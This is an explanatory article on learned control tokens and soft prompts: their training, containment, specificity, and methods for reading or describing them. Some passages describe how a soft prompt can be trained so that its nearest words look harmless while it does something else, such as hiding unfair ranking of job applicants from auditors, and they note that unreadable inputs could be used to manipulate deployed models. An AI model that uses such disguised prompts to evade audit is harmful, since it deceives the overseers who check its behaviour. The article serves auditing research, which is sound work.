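# Do Learned Control Tokens Do Only What They Were Trained to Do?

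## What a learned control token is and how one is trained

A learned control token is a vector (a list of numbers), or a short run of vectors, that makes an AI model behave in a chosen way whenever it is part of the input. It works like an invented word, but its content is found by an optimiser, a program that improves numbers step by step, rather than written by a person. Researchers have trained such tokens to make chat models answer briefly, to make image generators draw one particular teapot and, in 2026, to keep ordinary users from accessing harmful behaviour. The tokens are small, and a developer can add or remove one without changing the rest of the model. How far a developer or an outside auditor could rely on one as a control depends on what else it does besides what its makers wanted.

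### From text to vectors

A language model computes with numbers, so a tokeniser first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its index in a fixed dictionary, the vocabulary. The model uses the index to look up a row in a table. That row is the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. Its length is the embedding width, $d$. In a model of width 4,096, the word "short" enters as 4,096 numbers. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) describes the same steps for image generators that take written prompts.

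After the lookup, the model does arithmetic on these vectors using billions of other numbers, called weights, which it learned in its original training. The result is a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The model can do this arithmetic on any vector with 4,096 dimensions, whether or not the vector comes from the embedding table. The table's 128,000 entries are only 128,000 points in that space, and a learned token is a point that isn't among them.

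### How gradient descent finds the vector

Training starts from examples. Each pairs an input $x$ that contains the new token with an output $y$ that shows the desired behaviour. The new vector $e$ usually begins as a copy of some bland existing embedding, such as that of "general" or "thing". The model computes how probable it finds $y$ given $x$, and the loss is a number that falls as that probability rises. Backpropagation, the standard method for tracing a loss back through a network, then gives the gradient: for each of the $d$ numbers in $e$, how fast the loss would change if that number rose slightly. The optimiser moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The weights $\theta$, including all the old embeddings, stay as they were, which is what "frozen model" means. In symbols:

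$$\min_{e}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta,e)\big], \qquad \text{for example } \mathcal{L} = -\log p_{\theta,e}(y\mid x)$$

$D$ is the set of examples, and the optimiser can change only $e$. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) uses the likelihood loss on the right. Other work uses a different $\mathcal{L}$. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) adds a rejected answer to each example and uses a preference loss, which falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. For pictures, Gal and colleagues use a loss that measures how well the generator removes noise from photographs of the object.

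The number of trainable values is the model's width multiplied by the number of tokens. At width 4,096, one token has 4,096 values and 20 tokens have 81,920. The largest model that Lester and colleagues used has 11 billion weights, so 20 tokens come to less than a thousandth of one per cent of it, and even a single token gave strong results there. LoRA, a common alternative, trains small matrices that add a correction to the weights. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained 3,407,872 values with LoRA for a job that they also gave to one token of 4,096 values. Although a token has few values, training it still requires passing each gradient back through the whole frozen network.

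### Soft prompts, neologisms and pseudo-words

The literature has three names for learned tokens, which differ mainly in how the token gets into the input. A soft prompt is a sequence of learned tokens that a developer places before every input of a task, though one 2026 method for models that take images puts it between the picture and the text. The user need not know it is there. A neologism is a single learned token that the user puts into an ordinary sentence, as in "Give me a [new word] answer". A pseudo-word is the equivalent in image generation. Gal and colleagues learn one from three to five pictures of an object, then use it in a prompt to request a photograph of that object on the beach.

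How a learned token is used affects what a test has to cover. A soft prompt always sits in the same place, but a neologism or pseudo-word can appear after "not", beside another learned token, or in a kind of sentence absent from its training.

All three differ from tokens that get their meaning when the whole model is trained. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) lists several of these, including control codes that mark the kind of text to come and tags that label training documents as good or bad. Because training adapts the network to these tokens, almost any starting vector will do. When the model is frozen, the optimiser can change only the vector, so the vector has to fit the existing network.

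### Three tests

"Does the token do only what it was trained to do?" runs together three questions that have different answers.

- **Containment:** without the token, does the model behave as it did before?
- **Specificity:** with the token, does the target behaviour change and nothing else?
- **Readability:** does a description in ordinary language correctly say what the token does?

Containment comes free with a frozen model. Take any input $x$ made only of old tokens. Every vector that enters the network comes from the old table, every weight is the old weight, and $e$ appears nowhere in the calculation. Hence

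$$p_{\theta,e}(y\mid x) = p_{\theta}(y\mid x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ without the new token.}$$

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, state this as a guarantee of "identical output when the neologism isn't used". The guarantee needs no experiment and covers untested inputs. Weight training offers no such guarantee. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) compares a soft prompt with LoRA, a form of weight training, on a model that answers questions about images. The soft prompt left the model's score on a separate question-answering test unchanged, as the equation implies, while the LoRA version that matched it at detecting objects lost 35% of the original score and the largest LoRA version lost 56%.

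The guarantee holds only if the model cannot produce the new token itself. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues meet this condition by leaving the output vocabulary unchanged. Park and colleagues do not block their tokens from the output, and Africa and Holmes deliberately add an output entry so that the model can name the new word. An extra output takes some probability, however small, from all the others, so the model matches the original exactly only when the developer removes or blocks that output. The whole input must also be free of the token and its effects. In a long chat, an answer that the token shaped stays in the conversation and influences later turns even if the token never recurs.

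Even with containment, inputs other than the token may bring out the same behaviour. Training the token leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the frozen model could already produce whatever the token brings out.

The equation no longer holds once training also changes the weights. The same weights process inputs with and without the token, so an update that teaches the model to respond to the token can alter its answers on any input. Developers can add token-free examples that show the old behaviour, but those constrain the model only on inputs that resemble them. Developers therefore have to measure containment. Africa and Holmes, who fine-tune the model after training their token, measure how much of the unwanted trait appears without it.

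### Why the training examples do not settle what a token does

No such proof exists for specificity, even on a frozen model, because the loss depends only on the training examples. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that the new word therefore comes to mean "whatever makes the chosen preference loss lower".

An invented example shows two ways in which this can go wrong. Suppose a developer wants a politeness token and collects 500 cooking questions, each with a polite reply. By accident, every reply is also under 40 words. Consider three vectors that the optimiser might find:

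| Vector (invented) | Cooking questions | Requests to review code |
|---|---|---|
| A | polite, usual length | polite, lists every bug |
| B | polite and short | polite and short, lists every bug |
| C | polite and short | polite and short, leaves bugs out |

Suppose the developer wanted behaviour A, but every training reply happens to be short, so the data also fit behaviour B, which is A restricted to short answers. If a quarter of the answers under A are short anyway, B gives each training reply four times the probability that A does, and its likelihood loss is lower by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ per reply. Minimising the loss therefore favours learning shortness, even though it was an accident of the data.

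B and C have exactly the same loss because no training example contains code. Which one the developer gets depends on the starting vector, the order of the examples and other choices made without code review in mind. Testing on new cooking questions from the same collection would not reveal the difference.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) separates these two failures. In the first, the training data favour the wrong solution. In the second, which the paper calls underspecification, many solutions score equally well and training returns an arbitrary one. The paper compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has infinitely many solutions. The analogy is loose for a learned token, because a network is not linear and a long answer imposes many conditions at once. The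 paper's experiments are better evidence. Models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed scored alike on ordinary tests but differently on tests designed to probe specific behaviour, in fields from medical imaging to language processing. Those experiments trained the models' weights, so applying the result to a single learned vector is an inference.

A vector of 4,096 numbers has room for much more than the intended concept. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained one input vector per text with a frozen Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model. From that vector alone, the model could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens almost perfectly. With random words, where the model's knowledge of English is little help, the limit was still 792 tokens. These vectors were trained only for memorisation, so the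 result measures a vector's capacity but doesn't show how much of it a politeness token would use.

Freezing the model also appears to help. Lester and colleagues trained on one question-answering dataset and tested on six others. Their soft prompts beat full retraining on four of the six, including by 12.5 points on a set of textbook questions, and lost by less than two points on the other two. They suggest that a frozen model is less able to memorise quirks of its training data. But in the same paper, a prompt probably did absorb what its training examples had in common. When they trained on a yes/no question dataset, the vocabulary words closest to the learned vectors often included "science", "technology" and "engineering", and about a fifth of the dataset's questions were about nature or science.

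Better data can close part of the gap. Africa and Holmes pair each answer that shows the trait with an answer to the same request that lacks it, so the trait is the main difference between them. In the invented case, the developer could add rude replies that are just as short. Even then, the preference loss that Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues favor has a second term that falls whenever the chosen answer becomes more probable, whatever happens to the rejected one, so the token can still lower the loss by making replies shorter. Matched answers to cooking questions also don't specify what the token should do when the request is about code.

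Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained a token on definitions of "recasting", a teaching technique in which the teacher repeats a learner's faulty sentence in correct form. With the token in its instructions, the model corrected 54% of the pupils' answers that contained no mistake, compared with 8% when it had no instruction to correct. With the ordinary word "recasting" in place of the token, the figure was 70%, and with the full definitions it was 90%. The token caused needless corrections, but fewer than the written instructions did, so a fair test of a token's specificity needs a written instruction for comparison.

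A test of a learned token's effect should also include an untrained vector for comparison. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) reports that inserting untrained random vectors raised one small mathematics model's score on a standard test from 34% to 62% when the prompt format did not suit the model. On another model and test, random vectors lowered the score from 86% to 76%. Part of a learned token's effect may therefore come from the mere presence of an unfamiliar vector.

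### Why a token need not be readable

The objective also has no term for readability, such as one that rewards $e$ for lying near a known word or fitting a short description. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) notes that a learned vector is very likely to lie far from every vocabulary entry. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues saw some of their vectors grow unusually long and tried a penalty to keep the length near that of ordinary embeddings.

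Another approach is to ask a language model to describe the token. The same group checks these descriptions by putting them in the token's place and measuring whether the behaviour is the same. Underspecification limits this check as well. "Courteous" is a true description of vectors A, B and C. Substituting it on cooking questions would reveal that B and C also make answers short, since courteous answers need not be short, but an auditor would learn that C misses bugs only if they thought to try a code review.

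## Soft prompts whose nearest words describe a different task

The quickest way to try to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the word whose embedding is closest to it, so that 14 vectors become a string of 14 words. If this nearest-word reading worked, an auditor could check a soft prompt almost as easily as a written instruction.

"Closest" usually means the highest cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some researchers use the dot product, which also depends on length. Lester and colleagues tried cosine similarity in 2021 and saw some promise in it. The five words nearest to a learned vector tended to be similar in meaning, unlike those nearest to a random vector, although the words in sequence made no readable text. When a vector started as a copy of a task's label,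 that label was often still among its nearest words after training. The label may have been useful for the task, or the vector may have just stayed close to where it started.

### Training a prompt to match the wrong text

Later that year Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, asked how badly the reading could fail. Their hypothesis covers any model, any dataset and any prompt length $L$. It holds that there is a small margin $\Delta$ such that, for every text $t$ of $L$ tokens, some soft prompt $\tilde P$ meets two conditions:

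$$\big|\ell(\tilde P)-\ell(P^{*})\big|<\Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{nearest}(\tilde P)=t$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the task's test examples and $P^{*}$ is the best soft prompt of the same length. Under the hypothesis, any text, even text that contradicts the task, can be the nearest words of a soft prompt that does the task almost as well as $P^{*}$. The hypothesis does not specify how small $\Delta$ is, so its strength depends on the values measured in experiments.

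To find such prompts, the group added a second term to the ordinary training loss:

$$\ell'(P)=\ell(P)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert P-E(t)\rVert_2^2}{L}$$

$E(t)$ is the embeddings of the chosen text. The added term is the squared distance between the soft prompt and $E(t)$, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives normal soft-prompt training. With a very large $\gamma$, the soft prompt would almost match $E(t)$ and do the task badly. The group mostly used $\gamma=0.01$.

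The group used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, and five text-classification datasets. They chose 62 target texts unrelated to these tasks, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. For each pair of dataset and target text, they trained three prompts from different random seeds. They also trained prompts with $\gamma=0$ for comparison. All the prompts started from the embeddings of the target text. The last column below gives the word overlap (an F1 score) between the prompt's nearest words and the target text.

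| Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, prompt held near irrelevant text | Overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes (SST-2) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes (SST-5) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer sought (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

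One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, though its nearest words exactly matched the target text, an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews, though its nearest words formed a line of computer code. When the match was imperfect, the wrong word sometimes revealed the prompt's actual task. In one film-review prompt, "passive sheep" in the target text became "terrible sheep", and accuracy was two points higher than with the perfect match.

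Instructions for other tasks reduced accuracy more than random sentences did on all five datasets. The vectors may have kept a little of the instruction's influence on the model. But on four of the five datasets, the vectors also matched the instructions more closely than they matched the random sentences, which could by itself explain the larger drop.

Prompts of only four tokens could not exceed 60% overlap while keeping accuracy on the news task, but prompts of 14 or more tokens reached almost complete overlap with little loss of accuracy. The mismatch also reduced accuracy less in larger models. On SST-2, accuracy fell by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) and by 0.2% in the largest (1.5 billion). All of these models are tiny by current standards, but the trend gives no reason to expect that a prompt's nearest words would be a more reliable guide to its task in larger models.

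The group also kept prompts close to correct, hand-written descriptions of each task. If closeness to the right words helped, these prompts should have lost less accuracy than the ones kept close to irrelevant texts. They lost 1.6% on average, while the others lost 1.4%.

Khashabi and colleagues warn that this mismatch could hide unfair behavior. Suppose a company sells a soft prompt that ranks job applicants and treats a minority group unfairly. The company could show customers the nearest words, which describe a fair ranking, and a customer who tested a few applications might not include any from that group.

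The experiments show that a soft prompt can be trained to have almost any nearest words, so an auditor cannot accept those words as evidence from someone with a motive to mislead. They do not show how often the nearest words are misleading when nobody intends them to be, because the experiments used a loss designed to find such prompts. The results also do not apply to methods that don't rely on nearest words, such as asking a language model to describe the vectors (*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, 2026) or training a separate model to translate them (*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, 2026).

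### Why one word covers so many vectors

Khashabi and colleagues give a two-part explanation but prove only the first part. Nearest-word reading divides the embedding space into regions, one per word, and every vector in a region is assigned that region's word. Each region contains infinitely many vectors, because any vector within half the distance from a word to its closest neighbour in the vocabulary must have that word as its nearest. The same argument works for every proper measure of distance.

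The second part of the explanation is that some vectors in a word's region do something substantially different from the word, which does not follow from the region being infinite. A soft prompt enters at the bottom of the network, so every later layer can amplify a small difference between its vectors and the word's. This is an intuition about deep networks that the results on model size support but do not prove.

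### Nearest words left over from the start of training

In November 2026, Zhang, Yang and colleagues published evidence on honestly trained prompts in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*. They started with models that had gained skill in mathematics, coding or other work through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They then trained soft prompts of 256 vectors to bring out the same skill in the earlier, frozen version of each model. Each vector started as the embedding of a randomly chosen vocabulary token.

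In each of the six models tested, between 84% and 100% of the vectors still had their random starting token as the nearest word in the vocabulary after training. Even so, in five of the six, the vectors had moved far from that token, with a median cosine to it of 0.25 to 0.34.

Both can be true because the starting word can remain the nearest word even when most of the vector points in other directions. A cosine of 0.3 means that $0.3^2$, or 9%, of the vector's squared length lies along the starting word's direction. The other 91% lies in other directions, but in thousands of dimensions it seldom points towards any particular word. At width 4,096, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx 0.016$, and the best match among 128,000 random directions reaches only about 0.07. Real embeddings are not scattered at random, so these figures are rough, but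 0.07 is well below 0.3.

The nearest words also fail to show what the prompt does in the sixth model, GPT-OSS. Training hardly changed the direction of its vectors (cosine 0.999), and their nearest words stayed almost the same. But the trained prompt for mathematics closed 86.8% of the gap between the frozen model's next-token probabilities and those of its reinforcement-trained successor, while the starting vectors closed 2%.

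This makes deception easier than *Prompt Waywardness* suggested. If vectors usually keep their starting word, a developer who starts from the embeddings of a harmless sentence and trains normally, with no extra term in the loss, may end up with a prompt that still reads as that sentence. An honest developer could also be misled, because one who starts from a description of the task would get that description back and might mistake it for something the prompt learned in training.

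Zhang and colleagues worked out what the GPT-OSS prompt does from the model's output. The prompt raised the probability of "But", "Check" and question marks and lowered that of "So" and "Thus", so the model questioned intermediate results before going on. They then replaced the soft prompt with a written instruction to question and check each result, which closed 2.1% of the gap. A longer version closed 1.6%, and a neutral instruction to read the problem carefully closed 1.1%. They conclude that a soft prompt "does not learn a message that can be put into words". Two handwritten instructions and one soft prompt are weak evidence for this, since a better instruction might close much more of the gap. But the result shows that a correct short description of a prompt's main effect can be nearly useless as a replacement for the prompt.

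Words may also be the wrong things to compare soft prompts with. In the image-and-text model of *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the text tokens nearest the soft prompt again stayed close to those from the start of training. The nearest image patches were more informative. When the request didn't name the object to find, so that the soft prompt had to supply it, the nearest patches became those of pictures that showed the object. This match disappeared when the request named the object.

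### How far soft prompts lie from ordinary words

In *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* (2023), Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, so comparing them with words may mislead. They also argued that inputs nobody can read could let an attacker manipulate a deployed model.

In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) measured such a gap for speech. They trained a single layer that turns each short slice of a recording into a vector, which a frozen language model receives in place of a word. The median cosine similarity between an ordinary word's embedding and its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary was 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.11 to 0.14 for the speech vectors. In one model, only two of 12,000 speech vectors had any word among their ten nearest neighbours. Vector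 length did not reliably distinguish speech vectors from word embeddings. The speech vectors were about as long as word embeddings in Google's Gemma models, but nearly 13 times as long in a Qwen model.

These vectors carry sound, and prompts for written tasks may lie closer to words, as the 0.25 to 0.34 in Zhang and colleagues' models suggests. But another test is relevant to any learned token, because it shows that moving a vector next to a word does not give it a meaning the model can use. Kielian and colleagues transferred speech vectors to a second language model, using a mapping fitted to the two models' vocabularies. With one version of the mapping, the vectors landed about as close to words as real words lie to each other, but the second model still could not transcribe the speech.

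*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), an article on a researcher's own site, describes a prompt of four vectors trained to make the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 answer as if it had read "Be concise". The prompt's nearest words were "London" and fragments of Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all at a cosine similarity of about 0.09. By the same rough calculation as before, a random direction in that model's embedding space would also have a nearest word at about 0.09, so the match with "London" is no better than chance.

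Soft prompts can work without being this far from words. In *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam (2024) trained prompts of 20 vectors for question answering on a 1-billion-weight Llama model, varying the starting points and the learning rate (the size of each training step). Some prompts ended up inside the cloud of ordinary embeddings and others well outside it. Both kinds worked equally well, though the distant ones took longer to train. The researchers judged position mostly from two-dimensional plots, which can hide distances in the full space. Still, the result qualifies Bailey and colleagues' finding, because distance from words seems to depend on how a developer trains the prompt rather than on what the task requires.

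*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) responds differently to Bailey and colleagues, treating soft prompts' ability to exploit a model's weaknesses as an advantage. An evaluator who wants to know the worst a model can do has good reason to use an input that exploits every weakness, whether or not the input is readable.

### Training prompts to be readable

If good prompts exist both near words and far from them, a developer could try to reward the readable ones during training. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* distinguishes two properties that such a reward must secure. A prompt is *faithful* if its nearest-word text captures what the vectors do, which one can again test by replacing the vectors with the text. It is *scrutable* if a person can understand the text. Khashabi and colleagues' prompts were often scrutable but never faithful.

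Scrutability is hard to express as a loss, so the paper uses perplexity as a stand-in. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and ordinary prose scores low. To make the text faithful, the paper searches only over real words, so the text is exactly what the model receives.

The first attempt used a gradient method called PEZ, which rounds the vectors to their nearest words at every training step. On yes/no questions with T5-small, a very small model, PEZ scored 38%, the same as no prompt, while the best ordinary soft prompt scored 62%. About 62% of the answers in this dataset are "yes", so always answering "yes" would score 62% and always answering "no" would score 38%. The soft prompt may have taught the model only to say "yes", which makes its lead over PEZ less meaningful. Its nearest words were mostly Romanian, with "yes" repeated many times among them. For once,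 the nearest words may partly describe what the prompt does, unless "yes" was left over from the start of training.

The second attempt used RLPrompt, a method that searches for word prompts by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for high perplexity. The task was the two-class film reviews and the model was DistilGPT2, which has about 80 million weights. With five-token prompts the results were:

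| Objective | Accuracy | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.81 | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| Accuracy, with a small penalty for unlikely wording | 0.71 | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| Likely wording only | 0.50 | Site Style Set Style : |

With 15 tokens, the perplexity penalty lowered accuracy from 0.78 to 0.69, and the sample prompt still didn't mention film reviews. It contained "Manager" seven times in a row. Repetition is an easy way to lower perplexity because a word that has just occurred several times is predictable, so the penalty made the text more predictable without making it comprehensible. These prompts consisted of words throughout, so the drop doesn't measure how much accuracy a learned vector would lose if it were made readable.

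The paper calls the trade-off between readability and performance fundamental, which is a lot to rest on one proxy and such small models. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, give reason to think that part of the cost comes from how one searches. They look for a question $q$ that leads a model to a known answer $a$, and they weigh two things:

$$-\log P(a\mid q)\;-\;\log P(q)$$

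The first term is small when the question makes the answer likely, and the second is small when the question itself is likely as language. Without the second term, a standard search finds unreadable strings that make the answer more probable than the real question does. Adding the term helped only partly, so the group replaced the search with sampling. Their program starts from a fluent question, repeatedly proposes replacing, inserting or deleting words, and accepts or rejects each change based on both terms. On 371 question-answer pairs with a 1-billion-weight Llama model, sampling gave the most fluent questions of any method tested, and the answers were only slightly less probable than with the real questions.

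That is easier than interpreting a soft prompt, because a factual answer responds to a natural question, while a vector trained on thousands of examples may not correspond to any sentence.

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* keeps the loss unchanged but changes where the vectors are placed during training. Instead of preceding the user's message, the soft prompt fills the gap in short sentences such as "Be ___", "Act ___" and "You should ___". This did not weaken the prompt for the "concise" target, where the framed prompt closed 99% of the gap to the behaviour that the written instruction produces, compared with 97% for the usual placement. The framed prompt did less well when the target was a brooding literary style produced by altering the model's internal activity rather than by an instruction, closing 66% of the gap compared with 76%.

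The framed "concise" prompt also looked more like ordinary text inside the model. The article tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rebuilds a model's internal activity from features learned on normal text. Halfway through the network, the tool's error on the usual prompt was about 50 times its error on random vocabulary tokens. With the frame, the error fell towards the level for random tokens. The evidence is preliminary, covering one small model and three target behaviours, but with the frame the model could also describe the prompt correctly when asked what it meant, without any use of nearest words.

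## Getting a description of a soft prompt from a language model

The words nearest to a soft prompt's vectors reveal little about it, but the model responds to the vectors consistently. This suggests putting the vectors where a phrase would normally go and having the model write out what the phrase means. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2025; first posted October 2024) does this with a method called InSPEcT.

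### How InSPEcT works

A language model processes its input in layers. Each layer replaces the vector at every position with a new one computed from that vector and those at earlier positions. Researchers call these intermediate vectors hidden states.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Patchscopes* that a hidden state can be read by copying it into a different prompt. In one example, they save the hidden state of the word "CEO" in a sentence. They then write a second prompt that repeats each of several words and ends in a question mark, and they replace the question mark's hidden state with the saved one. The model continues the pattern of repetition by writing out what it decodes from the copied state.

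InSPEcT applies this to a soft prompt of $n$ vectors:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save the $n$ hidden states at one layer, the source layer.
2. Write a target prompt that lists a few unrelated tasks with their possible answers, such as sorting customer feedback into bug reports, feature requests and compliments. End it with $n$ copies of the letter "x".
3. Run the model on the target prompt and, at a chosen target layer, overwrite the hidden states of the x's with the saved ones.
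4. Let the model finish the computation and generate text. Everything else in the list is a task description, so a model that can interpret the copied states as a task should describe it in the same format.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the copy can add information that the copied state did not contain. The text might also echo the target prompt, so Ramati and colleagues tried an empty target prompt and a line of dummy Latin. The model still produced relevant answer labels, though with a lot of clutter. For a soft prompt that sorts news, the empty version gave "World! Business! Technology!" and then continued with fashion, travel and gadgets. The example tasks therefore seem to supply mainly the format.

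### How accurate the descriptions are

Ramati and colleagues ran their tests on the same five classification datasets as *Prompt Waywardness*, but dropped TREC from the results because both the soft prompts and their descriptions were poor. For each dataset they trained 12 soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors and saved copies during training so they could compare weak prompts with strong ones. They used Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and Llama 3 with 8 billion, and the 2025 version of the paper adds a model with 70 billion.

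The researchers scored each description in two ways. Class Rate is the share of the task's answer labels that appear in the description. If a description of the two-class film-review task includes "positive" but not "negative", its Class Rate is 0.5. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the description shares with a correct one. The researchers wrote 8 to 10 correct descriptions of each task with ChatGPT's help and used the score for the best match, ignoring common words such as "the".

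The best descriptions had a Class Rate of 1.0 and a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 to 0.9. One was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative", which is exactly the task. Both scores rose with the accuracy of the soft prompt, and longer prompts gave better descriptions. Some of the rise with accuracy is expected, because a prompt that has barely begun training contains little to describe.

Both scores are lenient. Class Rate doesn't penalize wrong labels, so "World, Technology, Business, Sports, and Politics" gets a full score on a task with no politics label. For ROUGE-1, four graduate students rated the accuracy of 218 descriptions from 1 to 4, and their ratings correlated with the scores at 0.66. But of the 36 descriptions with a ROUGE-1 of at least 0.8, the students gave 18 a rating of 2 and only four the top rating.

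A soft prompt may use a label that its description leaves out. On the five-class film reviews, many descriptions mentioned only "good", "bad" and "neutral". Ramati and colleagues connect this to the model's errors, because the model labelled 50.1% of the "terrible" reviews "bad". However, it labelled another 43.1% correctly, so leaving out "terrible" exaggerated the weakness.

The paper's appendix also reports a small plug-in test, in which a description takes the place of the soft prompt:

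| Task | Description | Accuracy with soft prompt | Accuracy with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | A list of five topics | 95% | 8.4% |
| Film reviews, two classes | An instruction to identify sentiment | 90% | 75% |
| Subjective or objective | A definition of "subjective" | 96% | 62% |

Guessing among the four news topics would score about 25%, so 8.4% probably means that the model often failed to answer with a topic. A bare list of topics includes no instruction to choose one. Ramati and colleagues reply that they designed InSPEcT to explain prompts rather than replace them, and that their descriptions don't necessarily lead the model to output a label. That is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from these results whether a description is wrong or is correct and just works badly as an instruction.

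### Dataset shortcuts that appeared in the descriptions

In the experiment most relevant to an auditor, researchers looked for something that a soft prompt was not supposed to learn. They used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Some words happen to occur more often with one answer than with the others, so a model can get many pairs right by spotting these words without comparing the sentences. Earlier researchers had listed the worst of these shortcuts.

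Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts of 14 vectors on SNLI from different random starts, saving copies over eight passes through the data. They replaced the list of example tasks in the target prompt with a question about which features the task uses to choose each label. They then counted how often the answers used shortcut words, the five words per class with the strongest accidental link to that class. For comparison, they also counted the ten most common words in all the answers and ten words picked from the answers at random. Relative to answers from the untrained vectors, the shortcut words became more frequent from early in training, while both comparison groups became less frequent.

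They then checked whether the soft prompts made the model rely on these words. For a word $w$ and the class $c$ that it accidentally goes with, they measured:

$$\text{bias}(w,c)=\%\,\text{predicted as } c \;-\; \%\,\text{truly } c,\qquad \text{among examples containing } w$$

If 65% of the examples containing "outside" are truly entailment and the model labels 70% of them as entailment, the bias is five percentage points. The measure subtracts the true share because "outside" occurs more often with entailment, and a model that answers every example correctly should have a bias of zero.

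The bias was generally positive when the description contained shortcut words and centred on zero when it contained none. By a sign test, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was about 3 in 100 billion. That figure probably overstates the evidence, because all the data come from ten training runs and copies saved from the same run resemble each other. Training time could also explain some of the link, if both the shortcut words and the bias increase as training goes on.

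The comparison words came from the model's answers, not from SNLI, so the descriptions may reflect typical SNLI vocabulary, which includes the shortcut words. The association with biased predictions makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

Even so, this is direct evidence that a description can reveal an unintended effect. The wording of the target prompt matters, since the researchers had to ask about features to find the shortcuts. They also knew in advance which words to count. Without a list of those words, an auditor would have many short, noisy answers and no obvious way to tell a shortcut from a stray word, so the method is better suited to checking a suspicion than to finding an unknown problem.

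Ramati and colleagues accept that no single description is fully faithful, because the model generates text partly at random. They therefore combine the descriptions from several target prompts and look for what recurs. This averages out random errors, but it doesn't help if every description omits the same thing. They also propose a causal test, in which one edits a description, turns the edited text back into a soft prompt and checks whether the behaviour changes as expected.

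### Choosing the layers

InSPEcT needs no training, but the user must choose the source and target layers. A 32-layer model offers $32\times32=1{,}024$ pairs, and according to *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, most of them produce nonsense. In the tests with an empty target prompt, Ramati and colleagues' readable examples each used a different pair. For example, they copied from layer 6 to layer 13 for a description of news, and from layer 22 to layer 8 for one of film reviews.

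Trying every pair took about 25 minutes per dataset on one high-end graphics processor. The bigger problem is that the search chooses a description by comparing each candidate with the correct one, which an auditor who doesn't know what the soft prompt does won't have. The auditor could keep whichever description sounds most sensible, but that would favour the answer they already expected.

### A translator trained on pairs of prompts and descriptions

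In the same paper, published in May 2026, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill avoid having to choose layers by training a translator, a model that takes the vectors of a soft prompt as input and outputs a description. The translator starts as a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the model that the soft prompts control, and they fine-tune it with LoRA on pairs of soft prompts and texts.

No such pairs existed, so the researchers made them. For classification, they used a larger model to generate 5,500 small datasets, each with five related labels, such as star, comet, galaxy, planet and nebula, and 100 sentences per label. They trained a separate soft prompt of 20 vectors on each dataset, then trained the translator to output the five labels from those vectors.

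On datasets held out from this training, the translator had a recall of 0.80, meaning it named four of the five labels on average. Its F1 score, which also penalises wrong words, was 0.68. InSPEcT scored zero on both measures. For a soft prompt that distinguished analgesics, antifungals, antibiotics, antivirals and antipyretics, the translator named the first four and added "antiseptic".

That zero is partly due to how the researchers ran InSPEcT. A full search of layers would have taken about 95 days, so they picked one pair of layers using a small sample and used it for the whole collection. On the five standard datasets, where a full search was feasible, InSPEcT named every label for three. The translator named every label for four, and 83% of the labels for TREC, compared with 16% for InSPEcT.

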